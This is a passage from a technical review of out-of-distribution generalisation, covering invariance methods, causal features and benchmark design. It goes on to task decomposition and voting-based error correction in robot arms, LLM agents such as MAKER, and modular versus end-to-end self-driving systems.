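A value above 1 means task $i$ did harm. Harmful pairs became less common during training but never disappeared. Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to "task confounders", features that cause the label in one task but are spurious in another. They also prove a result much like Hu and colleagues'. The ratio alone can't confirm this explanation, since an update for one task could move the parameters away from good values for another even without spurious features.

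The shared layers in MAML that stayed stable under random label noise may still spread a spurious cue common to many training tasks.

### Causal features in tabular data

IRM may do poorly on images only because it fails to find the invariant features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) avoids this problem by using tabular data, where each column has a known meaning and people can pick out the causes themselves. It covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

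Each task has a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a broader set that arguably do. For diabetes, education and former smoking are in the strict set. Obesity is only in the broader set, because treatment for diabetes can itself cause weight gain. High blood pressure is in neither, since it is more likely an effect of diabetes than a cause.

In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. Models that used the broader causal set came next, and those that used the strict set came last. In seven tasks, models with the strict set did little more than predict the most common answer. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new environments was also no smaller for models that used causal features. In the five tasks where some features were clearly effects of the outcome,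 adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in new environments.

IRM and V-REx could run on eight tasks and never beat ordinary models trained on the broader causal set. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

These results are consistent with the theory, which says that causal rules have the smallest worst-case error when variables other than the outcome may change without limit. In the earlier example with noise of variance 1 in both $Y$ and $X_2$, the rule $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ has an error of ½, compared with 1 for the causal rule, $X_1$. If the noise in $X_2$ has variance $v$ in a new environment, the first rule's error becomes $(1+v)/4$, so the causal rule is better only if the variance more than triples. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal rules also did better only under a strong shift.

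They offer another explanation for why all the features work so well. The environments may be little more than reweightings of one another, with some kinds of people more common in one than in another. If the weights depend only on the features, the most accurate classifier is the same in every environment, so it makes sense to estimate it as well as possible. Causal relations can also vary by place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

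Some of the features chosen as causes are surely debatable, and many true causes are missing from the tables. Nastl and Hardt therefore tried removing or adding single features and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. The only exception was a task about predicting students' answers, where accuracy in new environments improved when they left out the skill under test, one of the clearest causes in the study.

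### Do the benchmarks contain the problem?

Supporters of invariance methods can reasonably reply to much of this that a method that removes harmful spurious features can't show a benefit on a benchmark that has none. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks lack such features. Their evidence is "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which models that do better in the training environments also tend to do better in new ones.

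Suppose, for example, that a model classifies coloured digits, and that shape is right 75% of the time everywhere while colour is right 90% of the time in training. If the model follows colour on a share $a$ of the images and shape on the rest, its training accuracy is $75+15a$ percent. If colour is right 80% of the time in the test, its test accuracy is $75+5a$ percent. Relying more on colour raises both accuracies, so a method that removes colour can only lower them. If colour is right only 10% of the time in the test, test accuracy is $75-65a$ percent, and it falls as training accuracy rises.

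A useful benchmark therefore needs a spurious feature that predicts less well than the invariant one after the shift. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, formalize this condition by requiring the spurious correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak. They find that most leading benchmarks fail this test because they show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

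*Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's datasets contain no explicit spurious correlations. For satellite images, WILDS tests models on later years than those in the training data, rather than reversing a correlation found in training. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, such as a new style of drawing, from correlation shift, and observes that most research had focused on diversity shift.

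A second defence is that harmful correlations do exist in these datasets but averaging hides them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched test sets for groups of examples where accuracy on the line breaks down, and found them in widely used benchmarks. A search for exceptions will usually find some, but these are more convincing because the examples in each group share a recognisable meaning. If this defence is right, the existing datasets may still be usable, as long as researchers report results for the worst groups as well as the average.

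Either defence explains why DomainBed's results don't refute IRM, but neither shows that IRM works when harmful correlations are present. Results from tests that do contain such correlations are mixed. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test. Domain-generalisation methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the added correlation.

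*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports a comparison on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, using a pretrained ResNet-50. Spawrious contains artificial pictures of dogs whose backgrounds are correlated with their breeds. In its hard version, several breeds share several backgrounds in training, and the combinations change in the test set. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

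| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 25.1% | 64.6% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Waterbirds | 23.7% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 55.4% |

On the first two datasets, the invariance methods beat ERM by a wide margin, as they should if the defence is right. But Medina and colleagues sampled equally from each environment for those methods and at random for ERM, so some of the difference may come from the sampling. ERM reached 86.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds in Qiao and Low's experiment without added label noise, which suggests that its 23.7% here is largely due to the set-up. On the hard version of Spawrious, where the correlations are designed to be harmful, IRM scored 20 points lower than ERM.

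Medina and colleagues' own method scored 66.3% on that test. It trains one network to classify the breed and another to classify the background, and penalises the first for using the same parts of the image as the second. Like the learned augmentation in Wiles and colleagues' study, it needs labels for the factor that the model should ignore.

DomainBed therefore did not prove the invariance methods useless, but they still have no dependable advantage. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to the methods' supporters to find real datasets where they succeed, and name two candidates, both in medicine: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

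When a correlation does reverse, the choice of data may matter more than the choice of objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour correlated with the label in the usual direction in the new environment, with a strength of 70%, the standard methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in a typical one. When the correlation was reversed in the new environment too, most of that difference disappeared. For a camera-trap project, this would mean looking for a few coyotes in places where they are rare.

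## Evidence from robots, software agents and driving systems

The benchmarks mostly test one decision at a time, such as naming the object in a picture. A robot, software agent or self-driving car makes many decisions in a row, so engineers can split its job into stages and train or check each one separately.

### Training a robot arm in parts

In *Towards Hierarchical Task Decomposition using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pick and Place*, Marzari, Pore and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and move it to a target. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They split the job into approaching the block, grasping it and carrying it away, and trained a separate network for each part. A fourth network then learned to run the three in the right order.

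Together, the four networks needed 316,000 training steps and about 18 minutes. A single network trained end to end with the same algorithm needed 1.4 million steps and about an hour to reach the same success rate, so splitting the job reduced the number of steps by 77%.

Splitting the task also added information, because each part had its own target and a reward based on the distance to it. Marzari and colleagues had also programmed working actions for every part by hand, and they used these for the other parts while testing the one in training. A task that engineers can already program part by part is about the easiest kind to split. The arm received positions as numbers, not camera images, so blur and fog could not affect it.

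On a real arm, the end-to-end network could pick up only the kind of block it had trained on. The split system also picked up a narrow cylinder, though it failed with a small box. The comparison was unequal because Marzari and colleagues fine-tuned one part of the split system for the new objects and left the end-to-end network unchanged. The result shows that one part can be easily fine-tuned without changing the others, but it doesn't show that a split system handles unfamiliar objects better without fine-tuning.

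### Rewards for partial progress

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses subtasks to train language models that operate simulated apps and households. One model, the proposer, explores the environment, invents a task and carries it out, saving a snapshot after each subtask so that nobody has to label the steps by hand. Another model, the solver, then attempts the task. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise the fraction of the snapshots it matched.

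The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts earn the same reward, it learns nothing from them. When only complete success counts, $G$ attempts with success probability $p$ all earn the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

When only full success is rewarded, eight attempts at a task with a 1% success rate all earn the same reward 92% of the time. If subtasks are also rewarded, and half of the failed attempts complete one subtask while the rest complete none, eight failures all earn the same reward only 0.8% of the time.

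Adding subtasks raised the success rate from 45.8% to 59.7% on AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps, and from 24.7% to 42.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. Simple AppWorld tasks showed little consistent benefit. The gains were largest on the most complex tasks and on those using two apps that appear only in multi-app tasks. One would expect this pattern if subtask rewards help mainly when complete success is rare. However, the comparison changed both the rewards and the tasks the proposer invented, so it can't isolate the effect of the rewards. The method also needs an environment whose states a computer can save and compare exactly.

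*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a perfect score on AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones. Its system uses separate components to plan, read the screen and act. It also verifies actions and has a procedure for recovering from errors, so splitting the task among components may not by itself explain the score.

### A million steps without an error

Small error rates add up over a long chain of steps, as in the earlier 100-step example. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how voting on each step prevented this in a task of over a million steps.

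The MAKER system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on one of three pegs and have to end up on another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The aim was to test whether language models can follow instructions for that many moves, not to find the solution, which a short program could do.

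Each call gave the language model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers for each step until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other.

To see why this works, let each vote be right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with $a+k$ votes to $a$. Its probability is $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^a(1-p)^{a+k}$. The first probability is always $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever the value of $a$. The chance of choosing the wrong answer is therefore

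$$P[\text{wrong}] = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with $p = 0.99$.

| Winning margin $k$ | Average votes per step | Wrong steps | Chance of no errors in the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
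| 5 | 5.1 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

The total risk grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and each extra vote in the margin divides that risk by about 99. A task a thousand times as long would therefore need a margin only one or two votes larger.

Voting works well here because the steps are small. If each call produced 1,000 moves, each with 99% accuracy, an answer would almost never be fully correct, and sampling enough matching answers would cost more than 10,000 times as much under Meyerson and colleagues' model.

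In the actual run, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a margin of three, and finished without an error. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding both kinds reduced how often the first two votes on a step were both wrong.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Two sample answers for that step mistook the bottom disk on the same peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. They gave different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as different candidates. If the positions had matched, the wrong move would have been harder to outvote.

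In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that such steps are common in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places on a line. They used one call per step and a winning margin of three, but not MAKER's filter for suspicious answers. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, this method solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side but only 16% with 12, although the larger puzzle takes only 168 moves.

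The model was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps, where more votes make the result worse. By the formula above, if each vote is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a margin of three and 2% with a margin of ten. When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves at a time and combined the overlapping predictions, which raised success to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. The smallest possible subtask is not always the best one, because a mistake may become obvious a few moves later, and a model that sees only one step can't detect it.

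### When one input misleads every voter

If a corrupted record puts a disk on the wrong peg, every voter may apply the strategy perfectly and still agree on a move that is wrong for the real puzzle. MAKER's format check would detect a missing or duplicated disk in an answer, but not a misplaced one.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models shared failures with nine voters. Each voter errs with probability $p$ normally and $r$ during a shared failure, which has probability $q$. If $H_9(x)$ is the chance that most of nine independent votes are wrong when each errs with probability $x$, the majority errs with probability

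$$(1-q)\,H_9(p) + q\,H_9(r).$$

If $p = 10\%$ and one input in 100 is corrupted so that each voter errs 90% of the time on it, a single voter is wrong 10.8% of the time and the majority 1.09%. If the errors were independent at the same average rate, the majority would be wrong only 0.13% of the time. Nearly all the majority's errors come from the corrupted inputs, and adding voters can't bring its error rate below 1%.

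A general theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Enough votes could therefore still correct the errors caused by light fog that raises each voter's error rate from 10% to 40%, provided the voters err independently in the fog. Adding votes would not help if the fog hid a pedestrian from every voter.

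Language models often share errors even on clean inputs. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated samples from the same model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three hardly helped. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. In their simplified model of voting, if voters had that correlation and were each right 80% of the time, the majority would still be wrong about 14% of the time, however many voters there were.

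Combining different models doesn't always improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that answered wrongly usually chose the same wrong option.

MAKER could sample one model repeatedly because the model's errors were mostly random. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, the model never failed on the same step twice. Errors are less likely to be random on questions that depend on knowledge or judgement. To withstand corrupted inputs, the voters need different sources of information, such as another copy of the record or another kind of sensor.

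### Modular and end-to-end cars

A modular driving system has separate components that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. A purely end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) argue for the modular approach on behalf of Mobileye, which develops driving systems. They say that an explicit description of the road may leave out something important but reduces the amount of training data the system needs.

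Their example is an unusual farm vehicle, which appears at the roadside much more often than directly ahead. A network trained with labels for every visible vehicle can learn from all these appearances, while one trained only on driving commands learns mainly from the few that affect the car's path.

They also estimate how long it would take to remove rare failures by collecting data. Suppose that a car fails in 1,000 rare situations, each of which occurs once in a billion hours, so that it fails once in a million hours. To reach one failure in ten million hours, the developer must fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day initially meet one failure a day, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz put the total at around three years. But the remaining situations appear less often as the developer fixes the others. The expected time is

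$$\sum_{i=101}^{1000}\frac{1000}{i}\approx 2{,}300\text{ days},$$

or more than six years. A modular system has rare failures too, so this favours splitting only if the extra labels reveal them sooner.

An end-to-end network can also learn from subtask labels, without a separate module for each subtask. *PRIX* (2025) describes a camera-based planner that scored 70.4 on a driving benchmark when trained only to plan. Its score rose as the researchers added training to detect other road users and to label regions of the image.

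The leading developers also mix the two designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules, which became hard to maintain, to fewer, larger models. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals can pass through the whole system, which also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts. A separate layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

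Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the old code was easier to debug but hard to write human values into, as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

### Driving with degraded sensors

Besides cameras, Waymo uses radar, which fog affects much less, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo also finds detailed maps helpful in poor visibility.

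Multiple sensors help only if the system can identify which one is reliable. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) observes that earlier methods often judge the reliability of a whole sensor or scene, although damage may affect only part of the view. PolicyFuser, one of the methods it reviews, makes a separate driving plan from each type of sensor and then reconciles the plans. This divides the task by source of information instead of by step, which suits corrupted inputs better.

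Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires a supervising driver, relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had added a system to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. Detecting poor visibility is thus a separate subtask that can fail at the same time as the vision it is meant to check. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

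A modular system with only cameras would face the same glare, so these crashes shouldn't be blamed on end-to-end training. *PriorEye* (2026) tests the value of other information by giving an end-to-end planner stored images of the surrounding area, which damage to the car's own cameras can't affect. Artificial dirt and fingerprints on the camera images reduced the planner's performance notably less with the stored images than without them, even though it divided the task in the same way.

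### What road data can show

Road data can show how often a complete system crashes in its operating conditions. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Investigations can also uncover a recurring weakness, as NHTSA's investigation of Tesla did, but NHTSA warns that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven in similar visibility.

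The driving records of Waymo and Tesla cannot isolate the effect of splitting the task into modules, because the systems differ in other ways. Waymo's cars drive without a human in selected cities, using detailed maps and three kinds of sensor. Tesla's system uses only cameras and has a driver who should intervene. That driver may prevent some crashes and fail to prevent others. The companies also use different training data and test updates differently. To measure the effect of modules, researchers would have to compare versions of the same car with and without them, using the same sensors, maps, routes and corrupted inputs.

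Mobileye's target is one critical failure in ten million hours. Even one system would have to run for about 30 million hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets this target. Waymo's 200 million miles amount to fewer than seven million hours at 30 miles an hour, and the software changed over those miles.
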